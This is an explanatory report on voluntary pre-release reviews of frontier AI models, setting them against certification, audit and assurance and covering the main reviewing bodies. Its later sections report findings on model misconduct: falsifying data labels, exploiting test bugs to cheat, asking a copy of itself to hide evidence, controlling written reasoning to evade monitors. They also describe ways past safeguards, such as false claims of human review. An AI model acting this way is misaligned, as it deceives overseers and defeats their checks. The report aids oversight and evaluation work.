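# Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models Before Release: What It Establishes and What Outsiders May Conclude

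## What pre-release review is and who carries it out

Someone who buys, insures or writes about an AI system may read that "this model was reviewed by an outside body before release". The reader learns only that an examination took place, not what the examiners looked at, whether their findings were good or alarming, or whether the developer changed anything afterwards.

Pre-release review matters because most readers cannot test a model themselves. They rarely have the skills, and they do not have access to the model before release. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, examined it. Ministers then told companies in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) that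 the tests had shown a substantial jump in the ability to mount cyber attacks. The companies had to take this on trust. The result was a warning, but a reader told only that the model had been "reviewed" could easily take that as reassurance.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable existing ones. Pre-release review means any examination of such a model by a body outside the developer before release, whether it produces advice, test results or both. A review is a consultation if it produces advice that the developer is free to reject. The reviewer is the government institute, non-profit or firm that examines the model. An outsider is anyone else who may rely on the review, such as a buyer, insurer, investor, journalist, official or member of the public. Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model,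 which reports the model's tests and safeguards. Outsiders often learn about a review from this document, and therefore from the company under review.

A model is released when people outside the developer and its reviewers can use it, and this often happens in stages. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). "Before release" can therefore mean before the first partners had the model or before the public did. In the second case, partners may already have been using the model during the review.

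### The course of a typical review

Pre-release review begins with an agreement between a developer and a reviewer. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute would get access to major new models from each company before and after their public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Jackson (2024) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding, so the arrangement lasts only as long as both sides want it to.

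The version of a model that a reviewer tests depends on what the reviewer wants to learn. Developers add safeguards that make models refuse dangerous requests. If a model refuses to help with a cyber attack, the tester learns that the safeguard worked that time, but not whether the model could have helped. Developers therefore frequently give reviewers versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. To learn how well the safeguards work, a reviewer has to attack the version that still has them.

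The fullest public account of the testing itself is the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which covers the institute's first year of work. AISI concentrated on misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), on effects on society, on systems that act with little human oversight, and on the strength of safeguards. It used four kinds of test:

- Automated evaluations put large sets of questions and tasks to the model. A second model grades the answers against criteria that experts have written.
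- Agent evaluations give the model tools and a multi-step job, for instance finding a hidden piece of text in a target computer system.
- In expert red teaming, specialists spend time with the model and try to get harmful help out of it or to break its safeguards.
- Human uplift studies compare how people do on a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

The first two are quick and broad. Red teaming and uplift studies come closer to real use, but they cover far less because they take so much human effort. Since time before a release is short, AISI was piloting a tiered system in which a worrying result at one level triggers more intensive testing at the next.

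| Tier | What it involves | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days; 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work to draw out abilities, new attack strategies, some expert red teaming | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, possibly human uplift studies | Several weeks |

AISI called the tiers a work in progress, and other reviewers may work differently. Under AISI's design, though, a review that found nothing may have stopped at the light tier, where AISI reports low accuracy and low confidence that the tests brought out the most the model can do. AISI says it is an open question how often light tests give a false all-clear. Even at the higher tiers, it wrote, it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out everything a determined user might.

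Reviewers first report their findings privately to the developer. In Anthropic's earlier work with the US centre, testers found that they could get past the model's safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by swapping characters in the text, and Anthropic then patched the weaknesses, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Review is most useful when, as here, it finds a specific flaw that the developer can fix. But Anthropic could also have strengthened some other safeguard, delayed the release, or gone ahead unchanged, because the decision to release stays with the developer.

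Publication comes last, and what outsiders get to see varies a great deal. AISI's findings on Mythos came out six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In the United States, by contrast, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed press accounts that the administration had told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing reports on leading models. The halt does not seem to have been total, since the centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, after those accounts appeared. But that assessment covered a foreign model that was already released. For an unreleased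 American model, the developer's system card may be the only public trace of the centre's work.

### The reviewers

CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the US government's main testing centre for commercial AI. It started in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reports, and took its present name in autumn 2026. It leads the government's unclassified evaluations, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which it calls demonstrable risks. Manipulation of users and bad medical advice would fall outside that focus.

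The centre is small. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts a government loan, which brings the year's total to about $15 million, and reports that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both estimates imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also credits the American centre with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, so it seems to lack money and standing more than skill. Its independence is also in doubt. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and in November 2026 the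 centre still had no permanent director.

AISI, its British counterpart, has been operating longer and is better funded. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute is not a regulator, does not aim to designate any AI system as "safe", and holds no responsibility for release decisions. AISI later gave a scientific reason for limiting its claims, saying that the field was too young for its evaluations to serve as certification, a formal statement that a model meets set requirements. It took its current name in February 2025.

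Britain has no major AI developer, so AISI depends on foreign companies and, lately, the US government for access to models. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public release, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back further models until US authorities had tested them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that a British minister announced on 12 October that AISI was again evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A buyer who knows that AISI tested one model should not assume that it tested the same company's next one.

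The other reviewers are private organisations. METR, a non-profit in California, is best known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can complete on its own. Apollo Research, based in London, specialises in deceptive behaviour by models, such as pursuing a hidden goal or behaving differently when they detect a test. Both have examined models before release at the invitation of developers. They bring expertise that a government may lack, and they can look at risks outside the national-security list. However, they need the developer's permission, and the Associated Press notes that the big companies can limit their access or do without them. Unlike AISI, private evaluators cannot use classified knowledge about threats.

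### How the testing agreements came about

Until late 2023, the companies that built the most advanced models did most of the evaluation themselves, and the UK government's founding paper for AISI points out that nobody outside could verify the results. That November, at the first global AI Safety Summit, hosted by the UK at Bletchley Park, governments and leading developers agreed that states should take part in testing new models before and after release. The founding paper records that developers remain responsible for devising and running safety tests, while governments add external evaluations free of commercial pressure and share the results with other countries where they safely can. These were political commitments and did not oblige any company to submit a model.

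The American memoranda of August 2024 made pre-release review a standing arrangement with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST announced that the US institute would also give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with the UK's AISI. That advisory role continued after the change of administration. Whittaker recounts in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that in autumn 2025 both companies described voluntary work with the British and American institutes to strengthen their safeguards.

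On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's priorities. Five developers were now taking part. The emphasis had moved from safety in general to national security, and the agreements allowed for testing in classified settings and for evaluators from other parts of government to participate. Within a week the announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website, with no explanation, according to CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The text has since been available on NIST's site.

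In the same announcement, NIST reported that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased. This figure is widely repeated, and heise online's *US agency to review AI models before release* took it to mean more than 40 models. But NIST counted evaluations, and one model can go through several. NIST also gave the figure after describing testing both before and after release, so the total may include both. The figure is good evidence that the centre has practice, but it does not show how many reviews found a serious flaw or how many changed a release.

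### Executive Order 14409

Four weeks later President Trump signed an order that made pre-release access more formal, at least for cyber risks. The third section of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, deals with frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things in consultation with other parts of government.

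A classified benchmarking process measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the section does not provide for telling the public.

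The other is a voluntary framework, to be designed with developers, under which a company may choose to do any of the following:

- ask the government to determine whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the company plans to release it to other trusted partners, under protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
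- work with the government to select the trusted partners who will get early access.

The 30 days are a maximum, with no minimum, and they end at the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, which found no other substantive difference between the two versions. AISI's three tiers would take more than a month if run one after another at their longer durations, so a reviewer with 30 days or less would have to overlap them or leave something out. A classified benchmark for cyber skills alone may well need less time, but it covers much less than an assessment of whether the model is safe.

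Under the section's final clause, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. On paper, a company can therefore release a model without taking part in the process, or take part and release it without approval. The clause doesn't limit the government's other powers, such as the export controls it later imposed on Anthropic's models.

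Outsiders can read the order, but they can't see much of what the agencies built on it. The benchmark and its threshold are classified. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in autumn 2026 the administration also declined to give the non-profit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the voluntary framework, despite an agreement reached in September after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

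## How advice, testing, audit and certification differ

In the voluntary pre-release reviews that CAISI, AISI, METR and Apollo Research now offer, reviewers run tests, report results and suggest improvements, but they do not certify the model. A certifier publicly states that a product meets published requirements, and can withdraw that statement. A review can be very useful, but outsiders can't rely on it the way they can rely on certification.

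Accountants and product certifiers have standard terms for the kinds of work an outside examiner can do. Their standards do not bind AI reviewers, but they are useful here because they define what the examiner commits to in each kind.

### Certification

The basic vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), also known as ISO/IEC 17000, by ISO and IEC, two international bodies that write technical standards. Certification is the last of several steps. First, someone states a requirement. An examiner then gathers evidence about the product, for instance by testing it, and a body decides whether the evidence shows that the product meets the requirement. If it does, the body can issue a statement saying so, called an attestation. An attestation is a certification if it comes from a third party, but only a declaration if it comes from the manufacturer.

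A third party must be independent of the provider and have no interest in the product as a user. If an outside consultant acts for the provider and under its control, ISO/IEC class the work as first-party, as though the provider had done it alone. An outside evaluator who works to a developer's instructions may therefore not be a third party. ISO/IEC give central government purchasing organisations as an example of a second party, because they have a user's interest in the product. A government agency that tests a model it hopes to use would arguably be a second party too.

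Four conditions for certification follow from these definitions and from the rules for product certifiers in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2012), also known as ISO/IEC 17065:

1. The criteria are public. ISO/IEC 17000 asks only for a stated requirement, but under ISO/IEC 17065 the scope of a certification identifies the standard that the product meets and its date of publication, so an outsider can look it up.
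2. The body reaches a conclusion on whether the product meets the criteria. A set of test scores is not enough.
3. The body addresses its statement to outsiders. Customers, government authorities and consumers are among the people to whom ISO/IEC think certification should give confidence.
4. The body is independent, and it can refuse the statement or withdraw it later.

The power to withdraw a certification matters because products can change after they are certified. ISO/IEC 17065 requires a certifier to have a legally enforceable agreement with its client. The client must report without delay any changes that may affect whether the product still conforms. It may not make claims beyond the scope of the certification, and it must stop using the certification in advertising if the certifier withdraws it. The certifier must take suitable action against misleading use, and this can include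 publishing the transgression. The American memoranda of 2024 were non-binding, so they could not impose such duties on OpenAI or Anthropic.

Even a genuine certificate shows only that a product met specified requirements, so it gives little assurance if those requirements are weak. ISO/IEC note that the assurance a certificate gives is not in itself a legal guarantee. They allow government bodies to certify with or without regulatory authority, so AISI could in principle certify models without becoming a regulator. It would need criteria, and enough confidence in its tests to say that a model meets them.

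### Assurance and audit

Assurance is a reviewer's conclusion, stated for outsiders, on whether a claim meets set criteria, along with the reviewer's level of confidence. This definition follows *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard for accountants from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The standard covers subjects other than past financial accounts, so an accountant could in principle apply it to a claim about an AI model.

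The standard has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion on the claim. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports in negative form that nothing came to their attention to suggest the claim is materially wrong. The work must still be enough to raise readers' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount.

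Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards block 95% of the attacks in a published set. An evaluator giving reasonable assurance might rerun a large sample of the attacks and check how the developer counted successes. An evaluator giving limited assurance might read the developer's records, question its staff and rerun a handful of the attacks. Both kinds of assurance inform outsiders only about the 95% figure, not about attacks outside the set.

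The negative wording of a limited assurance conclusion is easy to confuse with an ordinary remark that a reviewer "found no serious problems". Such a remark gives limited assurance only if the reviewer had criteria, planned enough work to make the conclusion meaningful, and wrote it for people other than the developer. A few days of automated tests that found nothing would not qualify on their own. If there is too little evidence, the IAASB requires the practitioner to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw from the job where the law allows it.

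"Attestation" has a different meaning in this standard. In an attestation engagement, somebody other than the practitioner, often the company itself, takes the measurements, and the practitioner checks the result. In a direct engagement, the practitioner takes the measurements. Checking the figures in a system card would be an attestation engagement, and running new tests would be a direct engagement. A buyer who reads that results were "independently attested" should therefore ask who produced them.

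ISO/IEC defines an audit as a process of gathering information and judging objectively how far something meets specified requirements, so the auditor has to know the requirements before starting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) applies this idea to AI companies. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. Such an audit would cover the company's internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. A test of one model before release does not cover most of this.

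### Test findings and advice

ISO/IEC define testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. A tester may add an opinion on whether the object meets a requirement, but doesn't have to.

Accountants have a close equivalent, the agreed-upon procedures engagement, governed by the IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020). The client and the practitioner agree on a list of procedures, and the client acknowledges that they suit the engagement's purpose. The practitioner carries them out and reports the factual results, without opinions, conclusions or recommendations. The practitioner gives no assurance, and readers draw their own conclusions. The report must also state its purpose and warn that it may not suit other purposes.

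"The model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks" would be a finding in this sense, because someone with the records could check it. The claim that the model adds little to the danger of cyber attacks would not qualify, since it depends on a judgement about who the attackers are and what tools they already have.

Published results from pre-release tests mostly resemble the findings in an agreed-upon procedures report. Under IAASB's rules, though, readers of such a report learn what the practitioner did and can judge the findings in that light. AISI has a good reason to keep the details of its methods confidential, which is to prevent anyone from using them to manipulate the results. But an outsider who sees a score without the tasks behind it has less information for judging the result.

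Of the four, advice gives outsiders the least to rely on. The IAASB excludes consulting from assurance altogether. Even an adviser's report that contains a reassuring opinion does not count as assurance if all of the following are true: the opinion is incidental to the work, the report restricts its use to named readers, those readers have agreed in writing that the work is not assurance, and the report does not present it as assurance. A developer that quotes such an opinion in a system card is showing it to people the adviser did not write it for.

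| Kind of work | What the reviewer states | What an outsider may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommendations to the developer | The developer received advice, which it may or may not have followed |
| Testing, agreed-upon procedures | Results of particular procedures | The tested version produced those results; anything further is the reader's own inference |
| Limited assurance | Nothing came to light to suggest that the claim is materially wrong | The claim has some independent support |
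| Reasonable assurance | An opinion that the claim is right, measured against criteria | The claim has strong independent support |
| Certification | The product meets named requirements | The product met those requirements, and still should while the certificate is in force |

An audit's result can fall in any of the last three rows, depending on how much evidence the auditor gathers and what they are willing to state.

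### How pre-release reviews compare with certification

None of the four common forms of review meets all the conditions for certification.

| Form of review | Public criteria? | Conclusion on whether the model meets them? | Statement to outsiders? | Independent body that can refuse or withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI testing | No announced pass mark | None announced for unreleased American models | Rarely, for unreleased American models | A government body, but it issues no certificate |
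| AISI testing | No; its methods are confidential | No; it measures capabilities and safeguards | Selected results only | Independent of developers, but it issues no certificate |
| METR or Apollo report | Only if the report sets them out | Only if the report judges a stated claim | Yes, if published | Can decline to give a view, but needs the developer's permission for access |
| Advice to the developer alone | None needed | None that outsiders see | No | Nothing to refuse or withdraw |

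The closest thing to a pass mark in the American system is the cyber threshold under Executive Order 14409. Applying it means deciding whether a model meets a criterion, but that criterion is classified, and a model below the threshold could still have weak safeguards or give dangerous help in chemistry.

Private evaluators have more freedom to reach a conclusion. If METR or Apollo examined a developer's argument that a model could not escape human control, and published a view on whether the evidence supported it, that would come close to assurance, though how close would depend on terms that outsiders seldom see. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of both organisations, write that developers usually grant access to non-public information under bespoke contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. They place the best current practice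 at the lowest of their four proposed "AI Assurance Levels". At that end of the scale, the assessor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system.

### What AISI says about its own results

When the AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, set out its approach to evaluations in February 2024, it described them as preliminary and "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". It gave developers feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy". AISI does not declare models safe, and it also would not vouch for its findings, even to the company that received them. A buyer who reads about those findings in a system card can hardly have more right to rely on them.

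According to the same document, AISI could not evaluate every model, so it chose models by how widely available they would be and by their estimated risk of having harmful capabilities, based on factors such as the computing power used in training. Selection was therefore a sign that AISI thought a model might be dangerous. Vendors are wrong to present a review as a distinction, and a weaker model isn't more suspect because AISI never examined it.

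Four days after AISI published its approach, Buckley (2024), in *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*, told members of the British technology trade body techUK that the evaluations were meant to give early warning of possible harm, not to label a system "safe" or "unsafe". A worrying score from AISI is therefore not a finding that the model is unfit for release.

Later in its first year, the AI Security Institute (AISI) described what a firmer verdict would need. It had begun to identify capability thresholds, which are abilities that indicate a severe risk and should trigger particular actions. It hoped eventually to attach tests to each threshold and define in advance which results would count as crossing it. This would meet the first two conditions for certification if AISI also published the thresholds and was willing to announce its conclusions. It would not establish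 whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for a model that had crossed a threshold.

These statements date from 2024, and AISI now has more staff and experience. But the whole field lacks the criteria, and more staff at one institute will not supply them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still described the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors as nascent.

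### Why other fields separate advisers from certifiers

Product certifiers may not advise their clients on the product they certify. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certification body may not design, manufacture, install, distribute or maintain the product, and may not offer its clients consultancy, which the standard defines as taking part in any of those activities. The ban covers the whole legal entity, so a firm cannot avoid it by moving its consultants to another department. The certifier may still explain its findings.

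In practice, an auditor may point out a problem, but designing the solution counts as advice. European Accreditation's *Question 49.4 ISO/IEC 27006-1 5.2.2 Conflict of interest* quotes the rule for certifiers of information security systems, who may identify opportunities for improvement during an audit as long as they do not recommend specific solutions. Standards Malaysia's *Relationship between Certification Bodies and Consultancy* (2020), a policy of the country's accreditation authority, has the same rule and adds that someone who has advised an organisation must wait two years before taking part in certifying it.

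Certifiers are barred from advising their clients, but European Accreditation's *Question 48.14 Management of CB’s impartiality* (2024) allows a certifier to advise a client in a field where it does not certify, once it has assessed the risk to its impartiality. This exception would leave little room for advice on a frontier model, since the model's safeguards against biological and cyber misuse arguably belong to the same product.

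A version of the rule already exists for AI in ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, which are a company's procedures for handling AI rather than its models. *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which India's accreditation board (NABCB) uses to examine these certifiers, reproduces the standard's ban on certifiers offering company-specific advice as a consultancy service. A company that wants both a certificate for its procedures and detailed help in writing them therefore has to go to two different bodies.

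Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 107–204*, 2002) bars accounting firms that audit companies with publicly traded securities from also keeping those clients' books, designing their financial information systems, valuing their assets or performing management functions. Other services, including tax work, need advance approval from the client's audit committee. The law therefore allows some advice, but not the kinds that would leave auditors checking their own work or acting as the client's manager or advocate.

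An examiner who helped build something has a reason to find it sound, because a flaw would be partly the examiner's own mistake. The examiner may also miss a flaw in good faith, having already overlooked it during the design.

### When a reviewer helps to fix a safeguard

When the US centre's testers told Anthropic that a false claim of human review got past its safeguards, they were explaining a finding, which even a certifier may do. If they had proposed exactly how the model should treat such claims, they would have been offering a specific solution, which a certifier of information security systems may not do. If they had helped Anthropic's engineers build the new safeguard, they would have taken part in its design, and ISO/IEC's rules would have disqualified them from certifying the result. As far as the published account shows, Anthropic made the repair itself.

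A reviewer who retests a safeguard with the same methods can miss the same flaws again, even if the reviewer took no part in the repairs. Suppose a safeguard has ten weaknesses and a reviewer's methods can reveal six. The developer fixes those six, and the reviewer tests again with the same methods and finds nothing, although four weaknesses remain. A second team whose unrelated methods also reveal six in ten weaknesses would, on average, find two or three of those four. The first reviewer's clean retest shows that the six repairs worked, but it provides almost no evidence about whether other weaknesses remain.

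A good reply is that finding and fixing flaws is the whole purpose of advice. The AI Security Institute describes the outside evaluator as a "constructive partner" to developers, and gives the example of a developer that strengthens its safeguards after hearing which attacks succeeded. The rules for certifiers are meant to protect a statement that outsiders rely on. Where nobody issues such a statement, withholding a useful suggestion would protect nothing and leave the public with a worse model. A two-year waiting period would also be difficult in practice. Mythos 5.1 followed Mythos within about five months, so a reviewer who advised on one model might be barred from reviewing several successors, and few other bodies have the skills to take over.

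The reply seems right about consultations, but it is weaker when the same reviewer's work must also serve as proof. AISI lists independent checks on companies' claims among the benefits of outside evaluation, citing the evaluator's freedom from conflicts of interest. AISI can work with a company on one safeguard and independently check another, but it is hard to do both for the same safeguard. If AISI helps design a filter and then reports that the filter held, outsiders should give that report less weight than one from a team that had no part in the design.

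Even advocates of stricter auditing would not separate advice from assessment as fully as product certifiers do. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to include recommendations, and would protect independence by other means, such as disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit roles. A government institute could also divide the work, with one team advising on the repair and another, which has not seen the advice, attacking the result. A certifier could not do this under ISO/IEC 17065, because both teams belong to the same legal entity. In a voluntary review, it would remove much of the problem of reviewers judging their own advice, but it would require a second set of testers and take up some of the few weeks available before release.

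## Checking what the reviewers saw and what they were free to say

After learning what kind of review took place, an outsider should find out how much the reviewers could examine. That depends on which version of the model they had, which risks they looked at, how long they had, and what access the developer gave them. The outsider should then ask who chose the reviewers and who could stop them from publishing, because even a thorough review does little for the public if the developer can withhold unfavorable findings.

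The developer's system card or the reviewer's own report usually answers some of these questions. If neither answers a particular question, outsiders should not assume the favourable answer.

### Version

Developers keep changing a model until release and often afterwards, so reviewers test a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point in its training. If the developer releases that same checkpoint, the results apply directly. Results from an earlier checkpoint are still informative, but further training can add abilities or change behaviour, so outsiders need to know what the developer changed between that checkpoint and release.

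METR (2026) evaluated the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Apollo Research had a "near-final, representative version" of the next flagship, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A near-final version is probably close enough for most purposes, although outsiders have to trust OpenAI that it was representative.

Test results can also depend on whether the model's safeguards were on. The security firm Gray Swan tested a checkpoint of Astra with safeguards enabled, using 1,810 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as web pages to make the model act against its user. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that runs Astra with different protections may see a different rate.

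One product name can cover several systems. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and added the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the same system card on 22 September. A week later it added "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The Apollo and AISI reviews in the card examined Astra. Someone buying dots should ask whether any reviewer examined the agents themselves, since an agent that runs all day with access to a company's accounts can go wrong in ways that a short test of the underlying model would miss.

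### Scope

Reviewers choose only a few risks to assess. In 2025 METR assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5 could speed up AI research more than tenfold, establish itself beyond human control, or sabotage evaluations. It concluded that GPT-5 did not pose a catastrophic risk through any of these three threats. A year later METR focused more on what GPT-5.6 Sol could do than on what the model was inclined to do, because METR thinks limited ability is still the more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control.

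A review's scope can be narrower than its title suggests. AISI's second review in the Astra card is headed "monitorability", meaning how well people or other programs can detect misbehaviour by watching the model. AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not directly test whether Astra evades monitors and made no claim about its overall monitorability.

A good result on one risk is no evidence about another. For example, a hospital that wants to use a model to sort patients by urgency learns nothing about the model's medical errors from a review of its hacking skills.

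### Time

Apollo had three days with Astra, about as long as the automated part of AISI's light tier. AISI's testing time for the monitorability review was "limited", and it could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent that works through many steps.

A well-prepared team can still do a lot in three days. Apollo ran the basic version of one test, a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, 10,000 times with Astra. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of those runs, or 0.17%, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had roughly a five in six chance of seeing no falsification. For rare behaviour, an outsider therefore learns more from the number of runs than from the number of days.

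Longer access also gives reviewers time to follow up on surprises and write tests designed for that model. A team with three days can run tests it has already built, but it has little chance to do either. AISI was still running follow-up experiments on one of its Astra findings when OpenAI published the card.

### Access

Query access is the least a reviewer can get. It usually comes through an API, which lets a program send requests to the model and receive its answers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) observe in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside evaluations of frontier models have tested checkpoints this way. Query access shows how a model behaves in the situations the reviewer thought to create.

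METR had more access than that for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it a "railfree" version of the model, which had reduced safeguards, and let it read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A reviewer who reads this may see that the model considered cheating or noticed that it was being tested. OpenAI also answered METR's questions about the company's practices and told METR about internal incidents, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR could not have learned about these incidents from the API, but it heard only about those that OpenAI found and chose to share.

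Government testers have sometimes had even more access. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the American and British institutes access to models, training data and classifiers in the safeguard work the companies described in autumn 2025. Classifiers are separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. A tester with access to the classifier can search for requests it fails to catch, instead of guessing from the model's refusals.

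Reading the chain of thought is becoming less informative. AISI told Astra how to write its reasoning, for example which words to avoid, and Astra complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can control its written reasoning could leave out anything incriminating. Reviewers' access to the reasoning therefore still counts in a review's favour, but less than it did for earlier models.

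The table compares five reviews. The Apollo and AISI entries come from the card that OpenAI published.

| Review | Access and time | What the reviewers examined | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5 (2025) | Full reasoning traces; background information from OpenAI | Automation of AI research, escape from human control, sabotage of evaluations | The conclusion covers only those three threats |
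| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Final version and one with reduced safeguards; raw reasoning; answers to a questionnaire; no number of days given | How long a software task the model can complete | The model cheated too often for a robust measurement |
| Apollo on GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Near-final version for three days, with visible reasoning for two | Strategic deception and sabotage, in six test environments | Short testing time; the model often remarked that it was in a test |
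| AISI on GPT-6 Astra, alignment (2026) | Raw reasoning; no number of days given | Attacks on targets outside the assigned task; sabotage of safety research | Simulated settings; few kinds of bad behaviour |
| AISI on GPT-6 Astra, monitorability (2026) | Raw reasoning; "limited" testing time | Abilities that could help the model evade monitoring | No agent tests; one score may be too high because the model had seen similar problems in training |

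### Why finding nothing proves little

A single success in a test is enough to show that a model can do a dangerous task. For example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra found a flaw in a widely used open-source database system and wrote a working attack that ran code on the server. A failure is much weaker evidence that a model can't do a task, because it might have succeeded with better instructions, better tools or more attempts.

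*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do, but not upper bounds. In one of its examples, GPT-4 Turbo first succeeded in 5% of cases on a set of tests for exploiting a common type of software flaw. A reviewer who stopped there would have reported that the model was poor at hacking. But when another team gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, it succeeded in 71% of cases on a single attempt and in all of them when it could try repeatedly.

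GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and evaluators have since become better at bringing out what models can do. But evaluations can still understate a model's abilities, and OpenAI states in the Astra card that its own evaluations are a lower bound on the model's potential.

Refusals can also hide an ability. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to create biological threats. Astra scored 63%, below the 80% expert baseline that OpenAI uses as a warning line. However, it had refused to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Astra's real ability on this test lies between the two figures and may be above the baseline. A reviewer who has only the ordinary version of a model should therefore report how often it refused.

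Cheating complicated METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment, for instance to extract hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

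METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, based on test scores that OpenAI shared and the long-run trend in AI progress. This judgement may well have been sound, but METR's own tests contributed little to it. METR (2025) acknowledged a similar gap in its review of GPT-4.5, explaining that its reassuring view came mainly from a general understanding of current models and that its tests could not rule out all large-scale risks. An outsider who quotes a reviewer's conclusion should check whether it came from the tests or from the reviewer's background knowledge.

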